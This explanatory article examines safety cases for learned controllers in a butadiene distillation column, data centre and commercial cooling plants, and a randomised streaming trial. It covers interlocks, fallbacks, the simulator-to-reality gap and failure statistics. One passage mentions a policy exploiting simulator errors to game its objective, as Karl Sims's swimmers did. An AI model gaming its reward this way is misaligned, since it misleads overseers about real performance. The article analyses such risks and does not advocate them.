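The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. Yokogawa first built a dynamic simulator, which reproduces how conditions in the column change over time, and trained the policy in it. The 2022 announcement describes a simulator based on the plant's design information, while Sakura mentioned actual plant data. Both may be right, since engineers often build a model from design documents and then adjust it to match measurements.

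Training in the simulator could show that one policy was able to hold the level and save steam at the same time, which was far from obvious after the earlier failures, but not how closely the real column would match the simulator. An oil refiner raised the same concern in a progress report recorded in the minutes of a safety council at the industry ministry, METI. The refiner reported that it had a model giving guidance on a real unit by the end of February 2021, but still had to correct for the difference between the simulator and the real unit and ensure that the AI was reliable.

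Engineers then compared the policy's choices with past operating data, looking especially at what it would have done when something went wrong. They sent a policy back for more training if they could not explain its behaviour or if its energy benefit was unclear. This was sensible, because a strange strategy may mean that the policy is exploiting an error in the simulator, as Karl Sims's twitching swimmers did. But a wrong policy can also look reasonable to an engineer, especially if the simulator is built on the same mistaken idea of the column that the engineer has. Engineers cannot find such an error by checking the policy against logs of the operators' own choices.

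In advisory mode, the policy's choices affected the real column for the first time. For six months the policy recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At their usual pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have made about 17,500 adjustments in that time. The team could see whether the level stayed steady, whether the butadiene met its specification and whether veteran operators agreed with the advice. A bad recommendation had no effect on the column if the operator recognised and rejected it.

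That protection also means that nobody learns what a rejected recommendation would have done, so the policy's most doubtful choices go untested. The share of recommendations that operators rejected would therefore be one of the most useful results of the trial, but the companies' accounts do not include it. Sakura said that the long review helped operators to trust the model. But trust can weaken the test if operators accept recommendations out of habit without checking them.

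Another limitation, specific to this column, is that the operators may not have been able to reproduce exactly what the policy would do on its own. One of the plant's staff remarked in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that a person cannot operate two valves at the same time, whereas FKDPP can. If so, the policy's simultaneous moves had their first real test under direct control.

### Direct control and its safeguards

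In January 2022 the team let the policy set the valves itself, within limits written as fixed rules. The limits are necessary because training alone does not guarantee that a policy will stay within them. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. A fixed rule can prevent a policy from opening a valve too far, which a reward can only discourage. But a long series of permitted valve settings could still flood the column or run it dry.

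The plant's alarms and interlocks deal with that danger by responding to the state of the column. An interlock might, for example, shut off the feed when a sensor shows that the column is nearly full, whatever the policy has commanded. All of these devices stayed active during the trial. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. The team had also planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned.

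Operators could also stop the policy at any time and go back to adjusting two valves by hand, since no conventional controller had been able to run them. This is a much better fallback than a tokamak has, because a person who normally acts every 15 minutes has time to notice trouble and take over. It may become less reliable over time, however. ENEOS Materials wanted automation partly because its experienced operators are retiring, and their successors will have had little practice with these valves.

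JSR and its workers bore most of the risk. Off-spec butadiene would have wasted the company's fuel, labour and time, and a serious accident with the flammable gas would have endangered people on the site and perhaps nearby. Customers were better protected, because JSR could not ship the product until it met its specification.

### What the trial found

The first run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The team had aimed for at least 30 days before the next maintenance shutdown, and the run ended when that shutdown began. All the butadiene met its specification, and no operator took over.

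The absence of takeovers during the 35 days partly reflects a decision to let the test continue. A member of the production team received several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. Direct control brought out behaviour that still surprised them after the engineers' review and six months of advice. In this case the surprises seem to have been good ones, and the staff later said they had learned from watching the policy.

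The winter run could not test how the policy would perform in summer. After the shutdown, the policy controlled the column again for almost a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that no problems occurred and that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. The staff say that the policy works within 5% of the target level, and they hope to narrow this margin to about 2%. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, and according to Sakura, by September 2026 it had run for more than four years without any problem related to the model.

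It is unclear how much of the 40% saving comes from the policy. A footnote to the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. This may be only part of the column's steam, although Donepudi and colleagues present the saving as 40% of the steam for the whole column. The comparison is also between two periods, and the companies modified the plant during a shutdown. Differences in weather, raw material or the supply of waste heat could also have contributed. A saving this large is unlikely to come entirely from such differences, but they could easily change the figure by several points.

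Manual operation is the right comparison for the plant's owner, who wants to know whether the new system is better than the old one. But it doesn't show that the column needed a learned controller, because a newly designed conventional controller might have done as well. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated chemical plant, the related algorithm performed about as well as an advanced model-based controller. AEI, a trade publication, reports that FKDPP settled a process in about 10 minutes while an automatically tuned PID controller took about 30, but that comparison was not made on this column.

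All the performance figures come from Yokogawa and its customer. Hasegawa's article and Control Global's sponsored report are hardly independent, and the European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* attributes its figures to the two companies. An outside firm, IoT Analytics, searched public sources to check the claim that this was the first plant to formally adopt reinforcement learning for direct control, but it did not check the figures on steam or failures. The basic result is still easy to believe, because the company kept the controller for four years when it could have switched it off at any time, and a troublesome controller would have lost it money on every bad batch.

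### Other plants and a standard product

Yokogawa (2025) has since installed several cooperating FKDPP policies at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The policies control a process in which a liquid amine absorbs acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from the natural gas. The engineers again trained the policies in a simulator and kept the plant's existing safety functions. They then introduced the system in three phases, each covering more of the process.

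Working in phases is especially useful with several policies, because each one changes the conditions in which the others operate, and policies that work well separately may disturb one another. In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15% and electricity use by about 5%, but Yokogawa had not finished its detailed evaluation when it announced these figures in October 2025.

The method became part of an ordinary industrial product in November 2026. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that the new version of CENTUM, the company's main plant control system, would include AI functions as standard. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a French news summary written by AI, the policy runs as a block inside the same controller that handles the plant's ordinary loops, and operators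 monitor it much as they would a PID loop. The summary gives the number of CENTUM systems installed since 1975 as more than 30,000.

Automated tools will make learned controllers much easier to install, but testing will not become easier at the same rate. Yokogawa (2023) advertised a service that let people without AI expertise create control policies. Donepudi and colleagues describe software that builds even the simulator, using two years of a plant's operating history. That history probably has the least data on the unusual valve movements a new policy might try, so the simulator may predict their effects poorly. At Yokkaichi, engineers and operators spent months looking for such problems. Other customers will have to do the same work, because Yokkaichi's record covers only one policy on one column.

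### Why the safety case rests on the interlocks

Even for that column, the record is weak evidence about rare accidents. By the 3/n rule explained earlier, 840 hours without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 280 hours, or one every twelve days. Four years of continuous running, or 35,040 hours, lower that limit to about one in 11,700 hours, or roughly one every 16 months.

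That is useful evidence about spoiled batches, but dangerous failures have to be far rarer. To demonstrate the earlier example target of one dangerous failure in ten million hours, the plant would need about 850 times as much experience as four years provide. An independent interlock can make up the difference. The last column of the table shows how reliable the interlock must be to meet the target if the policy's true failure rate is as high as the record allows.

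| Time without a failure | Upper limit on the policy's failure rate | Interlock may fail at most once in |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours | 1 in 280 hours | 36,000 occasions |
| One year | 1 in 2,900 hours | 3,400 occasions |
| Four years | 1 in 11,700 hours | 860 occasions |

The test record is therefore useful, since a longer one reduces the demands on the interlock. But the four-year row overstates the policy's record, because the plant stopped for maintenance during that time and the policy changed. Yokogawa's account of the project describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, while the 2023 announcement says the same policy stayed in use after a shutdown. They may refer to different shutdowns. Either way, the later years cannot simply be added to the 840 hours. The staff were also already working on another version, whose operating time would have to be counted from zero.

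An interlock avoids this problem because it follows a simple rule that stays the same when engineers retrain the policy. They can test it in an afternoon by feeding it a false high reading and checking whether the valve closes. They can also design it without predicting the policy's behaviour. In a conventional hazard study, a team asks what would happen if each flow, level or temperature in the plant were too high or too low, and whether the safeguards would cope. The answer is the same whether an operator or a learned policy opened the valve. Leaders of the Yokkaichi project helped to write Japan's official guidelines on AI in plant safety. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists the relationship between AI evaluation and such hazard studies among the main points of the guidelines' second edition.

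The calculation again assumes that the interlock is independent of the policy, but the two could share a controller as well as a sensor. CENTUM can carry out some interlock functions itself, alongside the separate safety and emergency shutdown systems it works with. A fault in a shared controller could then disable an interlock just as the policy malfunctions. A plant that installs the new version therefore needs to establish which of its interlocks have their own sensors, processors and valves.

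## Cooling plants: learning and testing on the live system without a simulator

The engineers at Yokkaichi trained their policy in a simulator, so its early mistakes did no harm. Engineers who cool large buildings often have no simulator accurate enough to train in. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists dependence on accurate simulators as one of the main limits on what reinforcement learning has achieved. Several cooling teams have learned from the plant itself instead.

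A large cooling plant contains chillers that cool water by refrigeration, pumps that send it round the building, and towers that release the collected heat outdoors, mainly by evaporation. Engineers understand each machine well, but a simulator of a particular building must also account for the sun on its walls, the people inside and the dirt in its pipes, and few owners of older buildings will pay for that. Owners who can afford a simulator may prefer it to training on the live system. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trained its policy offline because learning on the live system might breach service requirements or let equipment overheat.

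Cooling systems tolerate a learning controller's mistakes fairly well. An office that is a degree too warm for ten minutes is uncomfortable but not dangerous, and a conventional controller can usually take over. Data centres tolerate less error because heat can slow servers down or damage them.

### Google moves from advice to direct control

Google and DeepMind started in 2016 with an advisory system for Google's data centres. Neural networks recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators checked and applied them. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a reported 40% cut in cooling energy.

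According to Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, the operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more machines. But they found that carrying out its advice took too much effort, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met the safety constraints.

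Google built eight safety mechanisms into the system. One estimates the confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. Another checks every chosen action twice, first in the cloud against limits the operators wrote, then at the data centre against the local control system's own limits. A fault in the cloud software therefore cannot push the plant past the local limits. Operators can also switch from AI control to the plant's ordinary rules at any time.

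Google also confined the system to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle. This reduced the savings, and the company planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

At launch, the plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than they had before AI control, and after nine months about 30% less. Gasparik and colleagues attribute the larger savings to the growing amount of data. The season may have helped too, since one operator was impressed by how the system used winter weather to make colder water than usual. A comparison with a historical baseline cannot easily separate the effect of more data from the effect of the season.

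### Three hours of deliberate disturbance

A controller that discards every uncertain action cannot learn what those actions would do. Learning their effects requires a way to try them safely while the servers are running.

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, answered it with a short period of random changes within fixed bounds. They worked on a Google server floor with dozens of air handling units, each of which has a fan and a valve for chilled water. Every 30 seconds, they moved each fan and valve by a random amount:

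u(t + 1) = max(u_min, min(u_max, u(t) + v))

Here u(t) is the current setting, and v is a random number between −Δ and Δ. The limits u_min and u_max keep the setting within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. The maximum step Δ prevents large, sudden changes that could wear out the hardware. For a floor with no past data, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually.

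They used the results to fit a linear model that predicts temperatures and air pressures from the last two and a half minutes of readings and settings. The controller used the model to plan ahead, but it carried out only the first step of each plan and planned again 30 seconds later, which limits the damage from a wrong prediction.

To test whether the random changes were necessary, they trained the same kind of model on two other data sets and let each model control the floor for about a day. The table gives the cost of fan power and water, in arbitrary units, while conditions were close to their targets.

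| Training data | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random changes | 110.2 |
| A week of logs from the existing controllers | 117.9 |
| Three hours in which the controller always made the choice its model rated best | 140.4 |

The weekly logs contained 56 times as much data as the three hours of random changes but produced a worse controller. The existing controllers kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed difference from the temperature of the incoming water, so a model fitted to their logs could predict the air temperature by adding that difference to the water temperature, without learning what the fans and valves did. A new policy's own data can also be poor if the policy only takes actions it already predicts to be best, as shown by the controller that cost the most to run. Each test lasted only a day and conditions varied, but the model trained on random changes gave the cheapest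 cooling at both high and low server loads, and with both warmer and cooler water.

The new controller reduced costs by 6% compared with the old controllers when it had the same temperature targets. The saving rose to about 9% when the new controller directly controlled the temperature in front of the servers, which the old ones could not do. The old controllers were still cheaper when the load was low and the water was cool. Lazic and colleagues say that a precise estimate would need longer experiments.

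### Learning every day in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Jerry Luo, Cosmin Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, describes a harder test. Their controller ran two chiller plants, one at a university campus and one at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The people in those buildings would feel the effects if it went wrong. The cooling load also changed as people came and went, whereas the load in Google's data centres is fairly steady.

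The controller set 12 quantities, including the water temperature of each chiller, the flow through the pumps and the number of towers in use. It made a new decision every five minutes, so it produced only about 300 samples a day. The team retrained it daily on all the data collected so far. Facility managers expected it to match the old controller within a few weeks.

At every step, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the fixed limits. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, then predicted the results over the next 15 minutes. If μ is their average prediction for, say, a water temperature, and σ is the spread between them, the controller kept a combination only if

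μ + σ ≤ u

where u is the limit. Suppose the limit is 7.0°C. An action with a predicted temperature of 6.8°C passes if the spread is 0.1°C, but not if it is 0.4°C. The spread makes the controller more cautious about actions on which the networks disagree.

The controller usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after again adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of decisions, about 14 a day, it explored instead, favouring promising actions on which the networks disagreed because trying those would provide the most information. These actions had to pass the same safety filter.

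Fixed rules set the number of chillers to run. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so choosing that number required a forecast much longer than 15 minutes.

### Comparing two controllers that cannot run at once

A chiller plant has only one building to cool, so researchers cannot compare two controllers on it at the same moment, as a video service can by randomly assigning thousands of users to different algorithms. The plant's energy use also depends heavily on the weather. Luo and colleagues therefore alternated the learned controller and the incumbent, a set of rules written by engineers, from day to day for about three months at each site.

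Alternating the controllers daily gave both similar weather. It also balanced the days of the week between them, because a week has an odd number of days and a controller that ran one Monday was idle the next. The team discarded the first two hours after every handover, when the plant still showed the effects of the previous controller. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

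The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It broke the limits on temperatures and flows about as often as the incumbent controller, which suggests that it did not save energy simply by cooling less. Engineers had tuned the incumbent before the trial, which made it a strong baseline.

The design has some weaknesses. Two hours may be too short to remove every carry-over effect in a heavy building, whose walls and floors store heat for longer. The trials also took place between the warm and cool seasons. Savings were largest in cool weather and at low loads, and smaller when the machines ran near full capacity, because there was little left to optimise. The annual saving could therefore be lower than in the trials, particularly in a hot climate.

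Savings grew during the trial, as expected if the controller improved with more data. But the team was also fixing software, and the weather was getting cooler, so they could not separate the causes. They also could not test the parts of their system individually, because each version would have had to run long enough to encounter a full range of conditions. They explain why they added each part but cannot say how much it helped. A simulator would have made such comparisons easy, but the reliability of the results would have depended on the simulator's accuracy.

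### A model that predicted well and ignored its actions

Many settings never changed in the incumbent controller's logs, so a model trained on them could predict energy use well without learning what those settings did. When the team varied the settings in the model's input, its predictions often did not change, because it was relying only on the weather and the state of the building.

Such a model is useless for control. If it predicts the same energy use for every setting, the controller has no basis for choosing between them. The safety filter fails too, because the predicted temperature is the same for every action, so the filter accepts or rejects them all. The spread between the ten networks' predictions offers little protection if none of those predictions depends on the settings, since they may then be close together and wrong.

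An ordinary test on unseen data from the same logs would have missed the fault. The team found it by checking cause and effect. At a load of 200 tons, or about 700 kilowatts of heat, two chillers use more energy than one. At 800 tons, two use less. The team took a recorded situation, changed only the number of chillers in the model's input, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected one. Working with cooling experts, they assembled a few dozen relationships like this and combined the results into one score:

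score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / normal size of the change

A lower score is better. It became the main test for deciding whether to put a new model in control.

To improve the score, the team cut the model's inputs from 176 measurements to 50, leaving it fewer ways to predict the outcome without using the settings. They also gave groups of predictions their own networks and inputs. They accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error.

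Even so, the model did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, although the pumps use a lot of power. The team then discarded the incumbent's logs and trained only on the learned controller's data, which was about a tenth as large. This complicates safety, because the best training data existed only after an imperfect controller was running the building. The fixed limits and the incumbent had to protect the building in the meantime.

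The expected answers in the cause-and-effect tests came from experts and from the same historical data, so a model can pass by reproducing what people already know. The tests are good for catching a model that has missed something basic, but less useful for judging how well it handles an unfamiliar combination of settings.

### Limits that nobody had written down

Facility managers can look at a plant and say whether something is wrong, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Working with them and Trane, the team wrote 59 limits on the controller's settings and 24 on the resulting measurements. Some were simple, such as a maximum water temperature. One was a nested formula with six quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager, that could change over time.

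As at Yokkaichi, fixed rules could keep the settings within limits but could not guarantee the resulting temperatures, which also depended on the weather. The team considered including a penalty for violations in the reward, but found it very hard to get the managers to specify suitable penalties, such as how many kilowatt-hours a half-degree violation lasting ten minutes should count for.

Limits that seemed reasonable individually could conflict, and sometimes they ruled out every available action. The engineers traced the problem to particular combinations of limits and worked with Trane to correct them. They also compared the learned controller's decisions with those of the existing controller and found that the existing one sometimes took actions the learned one was not allowed to take. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

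The team relaxed the limits in these cases. That was probably right, since the incumbent's long use was evidence that its actions were acceptable, but the safety specification was still changing while the controller was running the buildings. The trial was also better at finding limits that were too strict than limits that were missing, because an overly strict limit blocks useful actions, while a missing one may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

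### Sensors and machines that changed

When only one chiller is running, the sensor at its outlet should give the same temperature as the sensor in the common pipe downstream. Luo and colleagues found that the two readings could drift apart, then jump back together when technicians recalibrated one of the sensors. Minerals, dirt and corrosion also slowly reduced the chillers' efficiency, and cleaning restored it at once. Several times during the trials, engineers changed the software that turned the controller's choices into commands.

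The learned controller adapted well to one such fault. The 45°F limit applied to the main supply sensor, but a chiller's own sensor read 2°F too high by comparison. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at the limit. A fixed rule would have kept the setting at 45°F and wasted energy making water that was too cold.

This correction can also push the water above its temperature limit. If a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor overnight, a request for 47°F will produce water at 47°F, 2°F above the limit, until the controller adjusts. The correction depends on the accuracy of the main sensor. If that sensor is wrong, the controller will hold the water at the wrong temperature, much as Choi and colleagues' simulated fusion policy held the wrong energy.

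Some faults were more mundane, such as sensors that stuck at one value, gave physically impossible readings or used different units from the limits set on them. The team's checklist from the first site made the second much quicker to prepare. Automatic checks caught many problems during operation, but others were found only because someone was watching closely or the building's own controls had taken over from the learned controller.

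### When the learned controller lost control

The incumbent ran each building by default. The learned controller could send recommendations, but the building accepted them only after an operator had turned a switch. An appendix to the paper lists the events that returned control to the incumbent:

- the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount
- it produced no action, because of a software fault or conflicting limits
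- Trane or the research team felt uncomfortable with its recommendations and disabled it by hand

After a manual shutdown, someone at Trane had to turn the switch again before AI control could resume. The building's management system also ran its own safety checks on every action and could change an action before passing it to the equipment.

This arrangement handles a controller that stops sending commands as well as one that sends bad ones, which is important when the software runs remotely. But the automatic return responds to a violation only after it has happened. That is acceptable where small violations do little harm, but it could be too late on a tokamak.

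The paper does not report how many times problems forced the learned controller to hand over to the incumbent. That number would help in judging both the controller's reliability and the energy savings. If such a handover came during a difficult afternoon, the incumbent had to run the plant for the rest of it, which could make the learned controller look better. Discarding the hours after a handover and matching by temperature and load should remove some of this bias, but perhaps not all of it.

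Daily retraining makes the safety record even harder to interpret, because each version ran for at most about a day. By the 3/n rule, 24 hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one every eight hours. The three months of operation therefore provide better evidence about the whole procedure, including the filter, the fixed limits and the return to the incumbent, than about any single policy.

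### A production data centre with no exploration

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained their controller entirely on 15 to 20 months of logs from two server rooms at a commercial data centre in China, without experimenting on the live system during training. The rooms run a large video-sharing website, so an overheated server would have affected its owners and viewers.

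These logs were as narrow as those in the earlier studies, because they came from conventional controllers whose targets rarely changed. To compensate, the team built into the model which cooling units affect which sensors and which sensors are near each other. A second network predicts backwards in time, and training penalises the pair if the backward prediction does not undo the forward one. Training also keeps the policy's actions fairly close to recorded ones. This reduces the risk of a wild action, but some of the best settings may be ones the old controllers never tried.

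The researchers first inspected the policy's choices without carrying them out. The policy then controlled four cooling units in each room, while conventional controllers ran the others. After those tests went well, it controlled six units and finally all 10 or 11. Between January and December 2024, it ran for more than 2,000 hours without breaking a temperature limit.

The policy reduced the cooling units' energy use, relative to the servers' use, by 14 to 21%. Much of this saving came from running the fans more slowly. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan at 90% of its former speed needs 73% of the power. The policy opened the water valves slightly more to make up for the reduced airflow.

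The policy may have achieved its savings by moving work to the chillers, whose energy the measure leaves out. Zhan and colleagues checked the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water, and neither changed noticeably when the policy took over. This is reassuring, though measuring the chillers' electricity would have been better. In Room A, the cooling units used only about 25 kilowatts, compared with 555 kilowatts for the servers, and the saving was around 5 kilowatts.

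The comparison is weaker evidence than alternating between the policy and the old controllers from day to day. The team chose periods with similar server loads, and the runs with all units took place in October and November, while the main baseline came from May. The team also ran the policy for 14 days and then the old controllers for 14 days, and the policy used less energy at every load. This result and the drop in energy use when the policy took over all the units make a real saving very likely, though its exact size is uncertain.

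The researchers could not risk testing other algorithms in the production rooms, so they built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. There, two rival algorithms saved energy but let the air in front of the servers exceed the temperature limit. A policy could fail in the test room on real equipment without affecting a customer. However, the room could not reproduce how 11 cooling units affect one another, so the team had to test that on the live floor.

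### Safeguards that depend on the model

The trials relied on very different protections.

| Trial | Main limits on the controller | Return to the old controller |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Uncertainty filter, two sets of checks, narrow operating range | By operators, at any time |
| Lazic and colleagues | Fixed range and maximum step for each fan and valve | Not described |
| Luo and colleagues | 59 fixed limits, 24 predicted limits, the building's own checks | Automatic or manual |
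| Zhan and colleagues | Penalties during training, actions close to past ones, smoothed commands | Not described, but old controllers ran the other units at first |

Limiting a fan to a fixed range works even when the learned model is wrong, but a filter that relies on predicted temperatures works only if the predictions are good. They can fail badly, as they did with the model that didn't take its actions into account. Google and Luo et al. used both fixed ranges and filters, which is much safer than using a filter alone.

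Zhan and colleagues' penalties are weaker than either. For a temperature T and a limit ρ, the penalty is proportional to ln(1 + e^(T − ρ)). The logarithm is 0.31 one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 one degree above it. Because the penalty rises smoothly, a policy can exceed the limit slightly if that saves enough energy. Making the penalty five or ten times as large had little effect in the test room, where the policy stayed within the limit each time, but Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may not be enough in some special conditions.

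If the 2,000 hours count as a test of one unchanged system, their record rules out violation rates above about one in 670 hours at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. During the early trials, the conventional units could also make up for a mistake by the learned ones, but this protection ended once the policy controlled every unit.

### Putting a digital twin first

Recent proposals would add more testing before live control. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the algorithms' growing sophistication. The share of operators who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024, according to a survey cited in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

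Zhang and colleagues' DCVerse platform tests each proposed action on a digital twin before sending it to the real plant. If the twin predicts a violation, the software replaces the action with the nearest one it classifies as safe. An expert can then approve the action, change it or choose a more conservative policy. Expert review is a useful check, but constant review would bring back the workload that led Google's operators to ask for direct AI control.

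The policies are also trained in the same twin that is later used to check them, so an error in the twin can affect both training and checking. The reported saving of 4.09% was also calculated in the twin. The twin's predictions of the plant's total cooling power were off by 1.86% on average, nearly half the saving. Some of that error should cancel in a comparison of two policies, but the new policy used less air and colder water than the old one, and the twin may be less accurate under those conditions.

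In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) propose a longer sequence for liquid-cooled supercomputers. Engineers would train a policy and develop its safety limits in a digital twin of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system, then test it on a small physical rig. The policy would next run in shadow mode at a real data centre before controlling a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. The physical rig matters because it can expose errors in the twin before they affect a working computer.

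Their own simulations show why the last step needs care. With conventional control, the groups of servers stayed within their ideal temperature range 77% of the time. This rose to 84% when the best learned controllers ran both the cooling towers and the server cabinets, but fell to 45% when a learned controller ran only the towers, even though the towers used less power. In Zhan and colleagues' server rooms, by contrast, savings grew as the policy took over more units, and temperatures stayed within limits. A partial rollout limits how much equipment a bad policy can affect, but engineers have to test the mixture of old and new controllers as a new system.

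## Video streaming: a randomised trial that contradicted the simulator

Unlike the owner of a cooling plant, a video service can run competing controllers side by side, and a bad decision only pauses one viewer's video. Researchers can therefore test almost any controller on real viewers and measure the sim-to-real gap directly. When a team at Stanford did this in 2019, a simple rule performed about as well as controllers that had beaten it in simulation.

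### Sharp pictures and empty buffers

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk in several versions, from small, blurred files to large, sharp ones. The player downloads chunks ahead of time into a buffer and plays them from there. Before each download, a controller called an adaptive bitrate algorithm chooses a version. It can measure how much video is in the buffer and how quickly recent chunks arrived, but it has to predict how fast the network will be during the next download.

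Suppose the buffer holds b seconds of video, the next chunk has size s and plays for T seconds, and the network delivers it at speed c. When the download finishes, the buffer holds

b′ = max(0, b − s/c) + T

For example, a two-second chunk in a sharp version might contain 11 megabits. At 5.5 megabits per second, it arrives in two seconds, so a six-second buffer stays at six seconds. If the speed drops to 1 megabit per second, the download takes 11 seconds. The buffer empties after six, and the picture freezes for the other five. At that speed, a blurred version of 0.4 megabits would have arrived in less than half a second.

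Always choosing the blurred version would prevent most stalls, but nobody would enjoy watching. Designers usually combine the competing aims into one score per chunk:

score = picture quality − λ × (change in quality since the last chunk) − μ × (seconds stalled)

The weights λ and μ set how much a visible jump in quality or a second of stalling counts.

### Five algorithms and 63,508 viewers

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) describe Puffer, a free website they built to stream six American television channels. Puffer randomly assigned each viewing session to an algorithm without telling the viewer which one. Random assignment spreads fast and slow connections evenly across the algorithms, apart from chance variation, so any difference in results larger than chance would explain comes from the algorithms.

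Between January 2019 and February 2020, 63,508 people watched 38.6 years of video, or about 338,000 hours. The main comparison covered roughly eight months of that period and 13.1 years of video. Picture quality in the table is measured by similarity to the original, in decibels, and higher is better.

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based control | Picks larger chunks when the buffer is fuller | 0.19% | 16.56 |
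| MPC | Predicts speed from the last five chunks and plans ahead | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| Robust MPC | A more cautious version of MPC | 0.12% | 16.01 |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| Fugu | Plans like MPC, with a neural network trained on Puffer's data to predict download times | 0.13% | 16.64 |

"Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve" reported in 2017 that Pensieve beat buffer-based control and both versions of MPC, with gains of 12 to 25%. On Puffer, Pensieve stalled slightly less than buffer-based control, a difference well within the margin of error, and its picture quality was worse. Only Fugu beat buffer-based control on both stalling and picture quality.

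The Stanford team designed Fugu itself, which is reason for some suspicion. But the assignment was random and blind, the team published its data, and it asked Pensieve's designers how best to set up their algorithm. It also trained six versions of Pensieve and used the one that did best in trials on a few real networks.

### What the emulator got wrong

To see why the earlier results had been so different, Yan and colleagues built an emulator like the one Pensieve's designers had used. It ran the real server and real web browsers over an artificial connection whose speed followed recordings from American home broadband. In the emulator, Pensieve stalled least, and for most of the algorithms fewer stalls came with lower video quality, but the real trial produced a different pattern.

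The team then trained a copy of Fugu on data from the emulator and used it to stream video to real viewers. It did far worse than every other algorithm, including the original Fugu. Both versions had the same design, so the difference must come from the training data. This result is the study's clearest evidence for training a system on data from its own deployment.

The broadband recordings had a different spread of speeds from Puffer's connections, but a version of Pensieve retrained on recordings from Puffer was still significantly worse than buffer-based control and Fugu. Pensieve was also at a disadvantage because it aimed for a high data rate and never received the picture-quality measurements that the other algorithms used. Yan and colleagues say it could still be useful for pre-recorded video on familiar networks.

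Fugu had an easier learning problem than Pensieve. Its network only predicts how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, and the server measures the actual time seconds later. Past downloads can serve as training examples whichever algorithm chose them. A conventional planner then uses the predictions to choose the video quality. Pensieve's network chooses the quality itself, so it has to be trained on the consequences of whole sequences of choices, which requires either a simulator or a great many real viewers.

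Fugu needed to predict probabilities as well as learn from real data. Its network gives a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time. When the team replaced these probabilities with a single best guess, viewers spent five times as much time stalled. A planner given only the most likely download time cannot allow for a small chance of a very slow download.

### How much video a small improvement takes

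The trial's other main finding was that even a year of data leaves considerable statistical uncertainty. With at least 2.5 years of video per algorithm, the 95% confidence intervals for time stalled still extended 13% to 21% either side of the measured value. Earlier papers had reported improvements of about that size or smaller, some from experiments lasting hours or days.

Only 4% of streams stalled, and slow connections accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls. Viewing times are also heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people watch for so many hours that they have a large effect on the average. At Fugu's rate, a year of video contains about 11 hours of stalling, so one viewer whose terrible connection adds an hour raises the total by 9%.

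People assigned to Fugu watched for 5 to 9% longer on average, but the whole difference came from the 4% of sessions that lasted more than three hours. The team could not explain it.

A rough calculation shows what a more precise trial would need. About 2.6 years of video per algorithm gave a margin of about ±15%. The margin on the difference between two such algorithms is √2 times as large, or ±21%, because both measurements contain error. Margins shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so to bring the margin on the difference down to d per cent, each algorithm needs

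n = 2.6 × 2 × (15/d)² years of video.

Puffer collected about 60 days of video per day. If it tested only two algorithms, the trial would take this long:

| Margin on the difference | Video per algorithm | Length of trial on Puffer |
|---|---|---|
| ±15% | 5.2 years | 2 months |
| ±5% | 47 years | 19 months |
| ±1% | 1,170 years | 39 years |

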